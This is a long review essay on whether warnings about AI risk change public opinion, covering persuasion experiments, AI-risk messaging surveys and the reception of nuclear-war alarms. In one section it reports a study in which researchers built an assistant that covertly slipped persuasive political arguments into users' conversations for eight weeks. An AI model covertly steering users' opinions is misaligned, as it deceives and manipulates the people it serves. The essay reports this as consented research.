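Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that staff at AI companies privately fear a catastrophe. If they do, 5 employees in 1,000 would give up valuable shares to say so, and if they don't, 1 in 1,000 would. A particular employee is then five times as likely to do this if the claim is true, so seeing it happen moves the reader's odds from 1 to 9 up to 5 to 9, a probability of 36%. A company spokesperson would call the product safe in either case, so the reader should learn nothing from that statement.

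But readers hear from whoever speaks up, not from an employee they picked in advance. At a company with 3,000 staff, the same invented rates give a 95% chance that at least one person resigns in alarm even if the claim is false, so a single resignation should raise a reader's belief in the claim from 10% to only about 10.5%. That is a good reason to consider how many colleagues back a witness up. Several of Coxon's colleagues did so within hours, which is stronger evidence than the resignation itself.

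Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken refined the theory in 1978 by distinguishing two reasons a listener may distrust a speaker. The listener may suspect the speaker of distorting the truth to please an audience or earn money (reporting bias), or of being honest but having seen only one side (knowledge bias). In their experiment, people found a speech against industrial pollution more convincing when they had expected the speaker to favour business, whichever bias they had expected.

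Coxon's unvested shares reduce the concern about reporting bias but not knowledge bias, because a researcher who spends every day among worried colleagues may come to share their worry without having better evidence than anyone else. Shumer gains less credibility, because people roughly expect an entrepreneur who sells AI products to say that AI is astonishingly powerful, although admitting that software now does the technical part of one's own job is a little less expected.

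Shumer's use of Claude also raises the question of whether AI authorship changes how readers respond. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read short arguments about policies such as paying student athletes. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, the psychologist Zakary Tormala reports that people were more open to an opposing message when they believed that an AI had written it. Neither team tested personal testimony, where the source matters more because readers can judge a policy argument without knowing who wrote it, while "I watched this happen at work" is evidence only if somebody did.

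### Five opinion articles

The closest relative of a viral essay that researchers have tested thoroughly is the op-ed, a signed opinion article in a newspaper. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, gave people one of five real articles or nothing, and then asked everyone the same questions about policy. All five articles argued for libertarian positions. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, wrote one, and scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote the rest. (Ekins and Kirby had ties to Cato too, and Cato paid the participants, but it agreed in advance that they could publish whatever they found.)

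The researchers ran the experiment twice. One sample consisted of 3,571 people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. The other was a group they called elites, made up of journalists, congressional staff, law professors, bankers and similar professionals. They emailed 32,498 of these professionals, and 2,181 took part, unpaid. Both counts come from *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, a later note that corrects several figures in the article without altering its conclusions. The elites did not see the climate article, because the researchers expected too few participants to fill another group.

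Participants saw each article with its original masthead and byline. The Mechanical Turk workers spent two to four minutes reading. The table gives the immediate effects on the issue each article was about. Effects in standard deviations combine four or five questions per issue.

| What the article argued | Mechanical Turk, main question (points on a 7-point scale) | Mechanical Turk (standard deviations) | Elites (standard deviations) |
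|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers, not taxpayers, should fund Amtrak railways | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Politicians bully scientists who doubt climate alarm | 0.43 | 0.28 | not tested |
| A flat income tax should replace the tax code | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Vouchers should replace government health care for veterans | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Wall Street does useful work | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

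All of these effects are clearly larger than chance would produce, except the flat-tax article's effect on the elites. The average effect of 0.52 is large for a few minutes' reading and well above that of the average fear appeal. Coppock and colleagues also converted the effects into rates of agreement, with the cutoff at the control group's median so that half of that group counted as agreeing with the author. By this measure, about 70% of the Mechanical Turk readers agreed, a gain of 20 percentage points, compared with 12 among the elites. The researchers had not chosen this cutoff in advance, so they also tried the 25th and 75th percentiles, which gave gains of 13 and 21 points for the Mechanical Turk readers and 6 and 11 for the elites.

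Two results suggest that participants were not just giving the answers they guessed the researchers wanted. Readers of the flat-tax article did not become more libertarian in general, and in the Mechanical Turk sample only 2 of the 20 effects on unrelated issues were statistically significant, when about one would be by chance. The changes in opinion also remained weeks later, when participants did not see the article again.

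The effects differed somewhat by party. On the main questions, the articles moved Democrats on Mechanical Turk by an average of 0.58 points and Republicans by 0.88. Democrats had more reason to dislike a libertarian argument, but they moved in the same direction as Republicans and about two thirds as far, which agrees with other evidence that arguments rarely backfire. Most of the gap came from the Amtrak and flat-tax articles. Among the elites, the researchers could not detect a reliable difference between the parties on any article.

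Unlike the essays, none of the five op-eds relied on the author's own experience. The op-eds also differ from the essays in length. Shumer's 5,000 words would take a typical reader about twenty minutes, and Coxon's thread less than two. The op-ed writers asked people to favour or oppose fairly specific things, whereas Shumer asks readers to believe a forecast and change their habits. The climate article had the smallest effect on the Mechanical Turk sample, perhaps because people had already heard plenty about climate change and made up their minds. If so, the essays should have had more effect on people who had never thought much about AI than on those who argue about it online, who were also the most likely to see them.

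### What is left after a month

Coppock and colleagues surveyed the Mechanical Turk sample again after 10 and 30 days. About half of the original effect remained on day 10. They had expected it to keep shrinking, but about half still remained on day 30.

The average effect of 0.52 standard deviations falls to about 0.26 after a month, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past roughly 10 people in every 100. On the agreement measure, a gain of 20 points would shrink to about 10. If the effect had kept halving every 10 days, only an eighth of it, about 0.07 standard deviations, would have remained on day 30.

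The researchers suggest that an article brings certain considerations to the front of the reader's mind, an effect that fades within days, and also tells the reader something new, which lasts. This is a guess, since they did not test the two effects separately. If they are right, a viral post would have little lasting effect on someone who saw only its first line, because a line such as "gambling with our lives" brings a thought to mind but supplies hardly any information. By day 30, 31% of the sample had dropped out, at similar rates across groups.

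The effects of stories last about as long as those of arguments. In the studies that Oschatz and Marker collected, the advantage of a story over a non-story was 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 at follow-ups between one day and six months later. These figures measure only the gap between the two messages, so both could have lost much of their effect while the gap stayed the same. Oschatz and Marker also found that the advantage fell by 0.002 for each extra day of delay, which they call close to zero, but over 60 days that adds up to 0.12, most of the advantage. All but two of the studies with follow-ups concerned health, and those with long follow-ups may differ from the others in other ways, so the evidence that a story outlasts an argument is weak.

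Persuasion sometimes grows over time. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students read articles on questions such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. Some students thought the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, and others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, articles from trusted sources changed many more minds. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, because readers of the trusted sources had moved back toward their earlier views and readers of the distrusted ones had become slightly more persuaded. Researchers call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget who said something sooner than they forget what was said. Herbert Kelman and Hovland showed in 1953 that reminding people of the speaker brought the gap back.

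The sleeper effect is hard to produce. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found it was stronger when people learned the reason for distrust after they had taken in the message. Many of Shumer's readers learned that Claude had helped write his essay only after reading it. They may have trusted it less at the time but kept some of the alarm. Forgetting the source would work against Coxon. His credentials and lost shares would help him most in the first days, and by October many people would remember hearing that AI might kill everyone but not that someone from Anthropic had told them.

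People also hear opposing messages. According to a summary in The Journalist's Resource, Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested the timing of such messages in two experiments in 2010, one of which asked 1,302 people about the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law. Opposing messages cancelled each other out when people saw them at the same time. When days or weeks separated them, most people sided with the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but those who thought the matter through carefully tended to keep their first view.

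Rebuttals of Shumer appeared within days, so anyone who read the essay and Kahn's criticism in one sitting may have kept roughly the same views as before. Someone who read Shumer in February and a reassuring article in April would probably have leaned towards the April article's view. Coxon's thread in September would then have had the same advantage over the April article.

### One conversation against eight weeks

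The clearest measurement of how much persuasion differs between surveys and ordinary life comes from a study of chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The subject was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Few Americans have firm views about it.

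For eight weeks, 1,422 of the participants used a version of the assistant that was instructed to slip in a sentence or two supporting the side they disagreed with whenever a conversation touched on jobs, money or taxes. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, 632 people in this second group had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view, and the rest of that group had a conversation about autumn.

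The eight-week covert campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot. The covert campaign won about 1 vote in 100, and the open conversation won 21 in 100. The covert campaign's true effect on the vote could easily be zero, since the margin of error is nearly 3 percentage points.

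Most of the covert arguments never reached the participants. The researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up easily, and halfway through they added a daily economics story and suggested topics to make it come up more often. Even so, 40% of the participants in the covert group never saw a mention of it. Velez and colleagues follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. In surveys, researchers make sure that participants receive the message.

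Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who did encounter the covert argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but still less than a fifth of 0.36. Low exposure therefore roughly halved the campaign's effect, and the brevity of the argument reduced it far more. The median conversation that mentioned basic income included 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open debate. Repetition didn't make up for this. The third of participants whose habits gave the assistant the most openings heard 2.4 times as many arguments as the bottom third, but their views changed no more.

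Some of this also applies to a text that a person reads once. Someone who reads Shumer's essay knows that a stranger is trying to persuade them and focuses on the argument, as people did in the open conversation. Someone who scrolls past a post in a feed is more like the covert group. Coxon's posts average about 50 words, almost the same length as the assistant's asides. If the chatbot result holds for feeds, seeing ten such posts over a month might have less effect than reading one essay attentively.

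The figure of 21 points does not carry over to essays, because a chatbot can answer each person's objections while an essay makes the same case to everybody. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that results in earlier trials depended heavily on whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The subject also matters. According to PsyPost, about six minutes with a chatbot moved Americans' views of a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. The open conversation on basic income moved people by the equivalent of about 12 points. Opinions on AI risk are probably harder to change than views on basic income but easier to change than views on Donald Trump.

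Nobody knows how long the 21 points lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so they never followed up the large effect either. A smaller trial on the same platform offers a hint. In that trial, the assistant made a positive case for social media to people who had agreed to discuss it. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that, or 60%, remained three weeks later. This is close to the half that Coppock and colleagues found for op-eds. A single persuasive text that people read seems to keep about half its effect for a few weeks, though there are only two studies and neither went beyond a month.

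### Readers who choose

In every experiment described here that found a large effect, the researchers showed participants the message and in most cases paid them. Outside a survey, people skip articles with boring titles, articles by authors they dislike and most articles longer than a screen. Coppock and colleagues say their estimates may be an upper bound. They estimate that even a very successful op-ed reaches about 0.2% of American adults. If it convinces one reader in ten, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points.

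The same arithmetic applies to a post on X. Suppose 1,000 people see Shumer's essay in their feeds, and 50 read it (an invented rate) while the other 950 see only the title. If the essay has the same 20-point effect as an op-ed, 10 of those readers newly agree that day, and about 5 still do a month later.

In trials where people were free to ignore the message, it had little effect on their attitudes. Coppock and colleagues describe one in which researchers sent randomly chosen Virginians free copies of a left-leaning or a right-leaning newspaper. The papers barely changed what people knew or thought about politics, although both raised support for the Democratic candidate for governor. They also describe an experiment that tested newspaper articles in the laboratory and in the field. The articles had large effects on some attitudes in the laboratory but changed only one in the field. Many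 people in the field trials may never have opened the paper, and essayists likewise can't make people read their work.

Choice could also make an effect last longer. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) repeated the usual experiment on messages over time, with health care as the subject, but let some participants choose what to read next. Those participants stuck with the first message instead of drifting towards the latest, because they looked for more messages like the first and rejected later ones. Someone who was alarmed by Coxon's thread and then followed three accounts that post about AI doom could stay alarmed far longer than an op-ed reader in a survey. Someone who first heard of the thread through a friend's joke may be just as hard to sway.

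## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Most experiments with warnings about AI were run after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and their results seem hard to reconcile. In one, 79% of readers said that a three-minute text had made them more concerned. In another, extinction ranked last among six themes that might move people to act. The researchers measured different things, and several of the experiments had no control group, which makes a text's effect look larger than it is.

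### Asking people before and after

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes ten surveys that the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, ran in December 2022 with 50 American or Dutch participants each. Participants answered questions, read an article or watched a video about AI as a threat to humanity, and then answered the same questions again.

The Observatory asked participants to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It counted readers as more aware if AI joined their list or moved up it after they read the article. Between 26% and 64% of readers met this test, depending on the item, and the average was 40%. These readers did not necessarily come to think extinction more likely. Someone who lists nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, then replaces the pandemic with AI after reading about AI wiping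 out humanity, may only have remembered that AI belongs on such lists. The Observatory also asked participants to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century, and the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

A control group would have answered the same questions before and after reading something unrelated. This matters because answers can change even if the article has no effect. Someone who has never thought about AI and extinction may quickly type 5%, then type 10% after a few minutes to think, whatever they read in between. People also know that the researchers chose the article for a reason, and may feel that giving the same number twice would suggest they hadn't paid attention. If, to use invented numbers, a control group had gone from 13.5% to 16.5% after reading about cheetahs, the effect of the AI articles would be 3.8 points, not 6.8.

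Even in a randomised trial with a control group, people who have just read about AI doom can guess what the researchers expect to hear. If the trial asks its questions only once, after the reading, they at least have no earlier answer to adjust to fit that expectation.

The Observatory's scoring rule also inflates its figures. For the probability question, it counted a higher second answer as an effect and a lower one as no effect. If an article did nothing, but 15 people in a group of 50 happened to raise their answers slightly while 15 lowered theirs, the article would be scored as having worked on 30% of the group. The average doesn't have this flaw, because decreases offset increases, but a few people can shift it substantially. If 5 people in 50 jump from 10% to 90% and the rest don't change their answers, the average rises by 8 points.

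The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-Risk in the News* covers 350 Americans who each saw one of seven articles and videos in April 2023. All seven items raised the average estimate of the risk, by roughly 4 to 11 points, and raised concern by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. For CNN and Fox News, though, the median estimate moved much less than the average, and the Observatory suspects that a few very high answers pulled the average up. It also thinks that trusted outlets work better, since 52% of the people who saw The Economist's item ranked AI higher afterward, against about 30% for the Fox items. With 50 people per item, two shares have to differ by about 19 points to be distinguishable from chance, and this gap of about 22 points is only just large enough.

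The 79% figure comes from an even weaker design. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, which took three minutes on average to read. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned (21% much more) and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson didn't ask how concerned they were beforehand, so readers had to judge their own change, and the question made it obvious which change Wilson was looking for. Twenty of the 100 were friends and family, whom Wilson thanks for putting up with months of talk about AI risk.

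Wilson also reports a Cohen's f of 0.228, which in this analysis measures how much the four texts differed from one another in their effect on concern. Wilson treats it as evidence that the texts shifted concern moderately, but f would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount. A story about humanity gradually losing control raised concern the most, though the differences between the texts were small enough to be chance.

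In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little or no effect. They also gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers rated AI's effect on society as worse and had less faith in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not shift and, surprisingly, the result on losing control of AI was inconclusive.

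The safety-testing questions differed between the first and second surveys, and everyone got the same version first, so some of that change may come from the questions. The other 718 participants read neutral explainers between the two surveys and could have served as a control group, but for the doomsday packet, Hou and colleagues looked only at the change within the group that read it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued the case of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised counterarguments. The 89 people who answered both surveys put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 50.5% on average beforehand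 and 56.9% afterwards, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. In a 2023 survey with a similar question, AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, so it was not a representative sample of the public.

Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. The op-ed experiments also suggest that a text moves people most when they have not yet made up their minds. The groups are tiny, and the speaker was one of the two people who ran the survey.

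### Headlines with a control group

Critics of extinction warnings say that such warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) examined this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the largest randomised test of messages about AI risk. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in all. Most were American, and 1,500 in the second experiment were British.

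Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with their opening lines. The headlines were about AI as a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. That is equivalent to roughly one reader in four moving up one point and nobody else changing. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the rise was 0.31, a smaller share of the scale. Chance could explain that result once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, three or four would have passed the usual threshold for statistical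 significance.

The capability question combined the likelihood that AI "will cause" each outcome with the likelihood that it will "be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. All of these questions measure something closer to estimated likelihood than to concern.

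Headlines about extinction probably don't distract people from AI's present harms, at least within one sitting. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18. In the second, readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the only result that supported critics' concern about distraction, and it was on the border of statistical significance after adjustment. In the third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

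In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe, and as something AI was more capable of causing. They rated the impact of the two as about equal, which is odd if they took the question literally, since catastrophe includes the end of civilisation. They may have put anything bad near the top of the scale.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiment tests individuals, but the critics' argument is partly about institutions. The result is evidence against the idea that people can attend to only one kind of danger, but it doesn't show whether talk of extinction draws funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms.

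Headlines are a reasonable stand-in for the line or two of the viral posts that most people saw, but the headlines in the experiment were not attributed to a named witness.

### Fear, hope and support for regulation

Hoes and Gilardi also asked about governance and petitions, but their article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. The best evidence on regulation comes from a smaller trial, a master's dissertation at Oxford. In that trial, 1,200 Americans were randomly assigned to read nothing or one of three articles, all explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear version described only the risks, the hope version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

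The fear article raised perceived risk the most. It cut the share of people who called the risk "extremely low" to about a third of that in the control group, and raised the share who called it "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. Readers also found it the least credible of the three, which reduced its effect. This tradeoff is broadly consistent with research on fear appeals.

Participants said whether they would support a federal agency for AI modelled on the one that approves drugs. All three articles raised support above the control group's. Average support was highest among people who read the hope article, but the differences between the three articles could have been due to chance. With about 300 people per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference between two articles only if it was larger than about 0.23 standard deviations.

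The author's analysis suggests that the hope article did well at least partly because its readers believed it and thought regulation would work (what Witte calls response efficacy), rather than because it made them hopeful. Readers who felt more afraid supported regulation more. This part of the analysis is correlational, since the experiment did not randomly assign beliefs about regulation, and the author calls the work highly imperfect, with too many tests and no firm hypotheses. Each emotion also had only one article, so some other difference between the three texts could have produced the results.

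The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development, while readers who felt hopeful were less supportive of a pause. This makes sense because people who think researchers are getting the risk under control have less reason to stop them. Fear and hope both slightly increased people's intention to read more about AI risk and talk about it.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* also reports a rise in support for a pause after people saw articles and videos about AI risk. It covers 300 of the Americans the Observatory surveyed in April 2023. The share who said AI companies should pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, rose from 24% to 39%. Support for having the government impose the pause if companies wouldn't rose from 22% to 35%. There was no control group,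 so something other than the articles and videos may explain part of these gains. The results also depended on which article or video people saw, and support for a pause by the companies fell after Fox News coverage.

If the fear result holds for other texts, Coxon's thread should have made readers readier to support a pause than Shumer's essay did.

Warnings about everyday harms can also change opinions about AI. In May 2024, researchers gave a nationally representative sample of 3,165 Americans a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks, some read one of similar length on its benefits, and the rest read nothing more. Both articles covered the same topics, such as jobs, health care and education. The risk article did not mention extinction, but warned, for example, that students might never learn to write. The articles changed people's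 beliefs about AI's effects and their support for developing it further.

An earlier experiment, published by Bingaman and colleagues in 2021, tested a single sentence saying that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55% supported AI development, compared with 58% of those who did not. The message may have had so little effect because it was so short.

An online experiment on AI's environmental effects is more directly relevant to first-person essays because it varied the messenger. Its negative message increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies, but it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. However, both messengers reported facts that others could check rather than making personal confessions.

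### What people find compelling

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led with 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia. Each person read one short story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake, a biased facial recognition system or a chatbot that gave dangerous advice. The team wrote two versions of each story, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics. All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

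Everyone read a story, so the overall rise has the same weakness as the Observatory's figures. The comparison between versions is more reliable because both sets of readers answered the questions twice. The most compelling story, and the only one set in the future, was about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. So a future danger can be vivid if the story is about an individual victim. Coxon's thread is about billions of possible victims but doesn't name any.

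In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans short messages on six themes, three per theme. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk came last, ranking worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

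A message scores badly if people often pick it as the least compelling of four. Participants had to mark one message in each set as the most compelling and one as the least, even if they would have signed a petition about all 18 messages or about none. The scores therefore show the order of the messages and the distance between them, but not whether the best message would get anyone to act or whether the worst would leave people unmoved. The study also had no control group that read no messages, and it didn't measure participants' views of AI before and after.

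Trippenbach and colleagues offer other reasons to doubt that extinction messages work, including people's dislike of thinking about their own deaths and their trouble with dangers unlike anything they have lived through. They also note that Google searches for AI regulation stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings and rose in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Their paper appeared three months before Shumer's essay, so its search data predate both 2026 texts.

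In their focus groups, however, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs could therefore be judged the most compelling and still, like Shumer's essay, lead readers to practise with a chatbot instead of calling a politician.

One of the 18 messages was a one-line first-person account, in which AI was a good therapist until it "made me doubt what's even real anymore". Its low score pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme. Ward's stories suggest that a personal account can do much better when it is long enough to describe a person and an event.

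### Trials of essays by insiders

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read Shumer's essay or Coxon's thread. The most similar studies are two trials of earlier texts written by people close to the subject.

The Observatory's April 2023 round tested seven items, including an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been warning about AI for about two decades and who argued for shutting down its development. The Observatory found that the essay raised readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, more than any other item. It raised concern by 1.3 points out of 10, about the same as a CNBC interview, and readers' stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause by 1.5. Fifty people read it, and there was no control group. Across both rounds, longer articles tended to raise awareness more, which would favour Shumer's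 5,000 words over Coxon's 340, but the trend is based on a few articles and has clear exceptions.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) ran a randomised experiment, but with AI experts rather than the public. Each participant was assigned one of four readings. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is the closest of the three to the 2026 essays. The fourth reading was a WIRED article that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

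Participants' opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field could not distinguish any text's effect from chance. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating a trend from a graph, which is also a common complaint about Shumer.

The trial was too small to support Field's interpretation that experts hold firm worldviews and resist changing them, though that interpretation may be right. Of the 111 experts who began the survey, 87 got past the reading, about 22 per text. With groups of that size, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, three times the average effect of a fear appeal. Field would probably have missed the effect even if Aschenbrenner's essay had worked as well on these experts as an op-ed did on Coppock's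 professionals.

### Concern and willingness to act

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 | 500 Americans and Dutch | Their own earlier answers | Estimated chance of extinction by AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 350 Americans | Their own earlier answers | Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points out of 10 |
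| Fear and hope articles, around 2023 | 1,200 Americans | No article | Fear raised perceived risk most, and all versions raised support for regulation |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | 1,794 people in three countries | Their earlier answers, and the other version of the story | One victim raised concern more than statistics |
| Hoes and Gilardi, 2024 | 10,800 Americans and Britons | No headlines | Rating of AI's capability for catastrophe rose by 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
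| Risk and benefit articles, May 2024 | 3,165 Americans | A definition of AI | Articles shifted beliefs about AI and support for developing it |
| Field, published 2025 | 87 AI experts | A WIRED article | No detectable effect |
| Wilson, around early 2025 | 100 Americans | Nothing | 79% said they had become more concerned |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | 1,063 Americans | The other messages | Jobs most compelling, extinction least |
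| Hou and colleagues, 2026 | 97 Americans | Their own earlier answers | AI's effect on society rated worse |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at a talk | Their own earlier answers | Estimated chance of disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |

Extinction warnings work in Hoes and Gilardi's study and come last in Trippenbach and colleagues' study. These results are compatible, because a warning can raise someone's rating of one risk while another risk still ranks higher. For example, a nurse might rate AI's capability to cause a catastrophe at 2 out of 5 and its capability to destroy jobs at 4. Five headlines about extinction could move the first rating to 3, and the nurse could still pick jobs when asked which message would make them contact a politician.

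In a 2023 survey, researchers asked Americans who disagreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war to explain why. The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems mattered more. Only 23% said AI wouldn't cause extinction.

Almost all of these results are survey answers, including answers about what people would do. Hoes and Gilardi also measured responses to an invitation to sign a petition, which is closer to action, but a signature that takes ten seconds in a paid survey is weak evidence of who will call a politician's office.

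The participants were also unusual. Hoes and Gilardi, the Observatory, Wilson, Ward's team and Hou's team all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. One reader of the Observatory's summary warned that its participants are well educated and liberal, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi partly addressed this by balancing their samples by ideology and gender, but the effect could still be larger or smaller among people who would never join Prolific.

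None of the studies in the table appears to have surveyed participants again weeks later. The Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect lasts, which matches what Coppock and colleagues found for op-eds. Nobody seems to have tested whether this holds for AI warnings.

The oldest results are also becoming dated. In December 2022, about 7% of the Observatory's participants named AI among their three likeliest causes of extinction before reading anything, even counting answers such as "robots" or "computers". By April 2023, after ChatGPT had made the news, about 12% did. Many of those readers were meeting the idea for the first time, and its novelty probably helped persuade them. The pause they voted on would have stopped companies from training anything stronger than GPT-4, but companies trained stronger models long ago. Even Hoes and Gilardi's participants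 answered more than a year and a half before Shumer's essay. An article that introduced people to an idea in 2022 or 2023 would now reach many who had already accepted or dismissed it.

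## What earlier alarms about nuclear war and climate did

Experiments on AI warnings measure a text's effect on a few hundred or a few thousand people on the day they read it. Some earlier alarms reached millions, and researchers surveyed the public before and after, occasionally for months. The best-studied are a television drama about nuclear war and two cinema films about climate change. One of the climate films, *An Inconvenient Truth*, is fairly close to an alarmed first-person essay because it is largely a lecture by Al Gore, a former US vice president.

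### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and the people in Kansas and Missouri who live through it. About 100 million people watched, more than for any earlier television film, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). That is an estimate of people watching a two-hour film, so it represents far more attention than 169 million views of a post.

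Both sides of the arms debate expected the film to change minds. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Some anti-nuclear doctors cleared their schedules for the next day to deal with distraught viewers, but the hotlines received few calls.

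Views on policy hardly changed after *The Day After* was broadcast. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans that evening, some before the film and some after. Other events had little time to affect the answers, so this comparison is cleaner than most polls, though it would miss any effect that took days to develop. They found that the film had not transformed views on weapons or nuclear war, and they saw no new anti-nuclear movement in messages to the White House, Congress and campaign groups. The one surprise was a rise in support for President Ronald Reagan, whose arms policy the freeze campaigners opposed. George Shultz, the secretary of state, had appeared on ABC straight after the film to argue that preventing such a war was already US policy, so some respondents may have been reacting to him.

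The freeze also had little room to gain support. Overpeck notes that by 1982, polls showed as many as eight in ten Americans favoured it.

People's feelings about nuclear war changed more. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war was more on people's minds after the broadcast, and people, especially those who had watched, were more likely to say that they intended to do something to prevent it. But they had less faith that their own political actions would help, rated their chances of surviving a war lower, and had less desire to survive one. Witte's model would predict less willingness to act when a film makes a threat feel worse and the remedy less effective, as this one did. The rise in intentions does not fit that prediction well, although people may not have carried those intentions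 out.

The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also studied the broadcast and similarly found that people thought more about nuclear war and knew more about it, but their views on policy changed little.

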